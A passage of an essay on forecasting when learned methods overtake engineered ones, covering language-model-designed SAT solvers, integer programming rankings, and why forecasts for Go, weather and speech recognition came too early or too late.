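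These solvers are specialized, and most reject formulas from other families. But the researchers also combined more than a hundred prototypes into a general solver, which they say won the "SAT track" in 2026. They probably mean the ranking for formulas that have a solution, since they list satsuma-iter+kissat as the overall winner. The competition's proceedings had not appeared when they wrote, and it is unclear whether their solver beat the hand-written ones directly or won a category for AI-generated solvers.

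Whether such a solver counts as a challenger depends on what has to be learned. By the definition used so far, it arguably does. A language model did the designer's work, but the finished program is ordinary code that still solves the formula with engineered search, and 57.5% of the specialists still use conflict-driven clause learning.

Learning inside the running solver has achieved less. A hard formula can be split into easier cases by fixing some of its variables, and *Learning How to Cube* (2026) trained a language model to choose the splits. On 100 competition formulas, the model matched but did not beat the best hand-designed rule when allowed five attempts. *AutoSAT* used language models to rewrite a solver's rules of thumb. The rewritten solver beat MiniSat, an older solver, on 12 of 19 collections of formulas, but Kissat on only four.

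The need for certainty affects where learning can help. A slightly wrong weather forecast can still be the best available, but a nearly correct proof is worthless. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) stresses that any change a language model makes to a solver must keep the solver's answers correct. A learned component can safely suggest where to search, because a bad suggestion only wastes time. Checking each answer independently makes even an untrusted solver safe to run.

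Integer programming looks for the best whole-number solution to a set of constraints. In its simplest form, every variable is 0 or 1. Conventional engineered solvers also took the top two places in a 2026 ranking by the French laboratory CRIL for one type of 0-or-1 problem. UWrMaxSat-SCIP came first, solving 179 of 208 problems, and Google's OR-Tools CP-SAT came second with 175.

No well-known forecast gave a date for learned solvers to take over, so there is no forecast error to measure. Forecasters could have used competition results to track the progress of hand-engineered solvers, but they had no comparable record for solvers that learned to do the whole job. The agent-written solvers appeared within about a year of the first win by a solver tuned by a language model, which again gave forecasters very little notice.

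### Why the errors ran in both directions

The forecasts for Go and weather, by contrast, put the switch too late. Coulom's guess for Go was eight years late, and Schultz and colleagues thought fundamental breakthroughs were still needed less than two years before learned weather models took the lead. In both fields, a single team could produce the decisive result on an existing test.

A product or a change in a profession depends on many conditions being met at once. If a driverless taxi service needs five independent conditions, such as safe driving, permits and affordable sensors, and each has an 80% chance of being met by a given year, the chance of meeting all five by then is only 33%. Someone who considers each condition separately will think them all likely and predict too early a date. This would explain why speech researchers were too optimistic about dictation and captions but too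 pessimistic about the methods inside recognisers.

The pattern has exceptions. Around 1990, neural networks looked ready to overtake the older speech recognisers, about twenty years before they did. That was a mistaken forecast about a method. Extrapolating Go programs' improvement of one stone a year also gave too early a date for a 2-dan program, although that forecast concerned only playing strength.

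Some of this pattern also comes from the choice of cases. Forecasts can prove too late only in fields that have already switched. In other fields, any forecast whose date has passed was too early, and the sceptics can't yet be proved wrong. Go and weather are on the list because learned methods won there, and radiology is on it because a famous prediction failed. A fair count would need to start with a list of fields drawn up in, say, 2010 and follow all of them. Moore's twelve statements come closest to that, but they cover a single field and mostly concern products.
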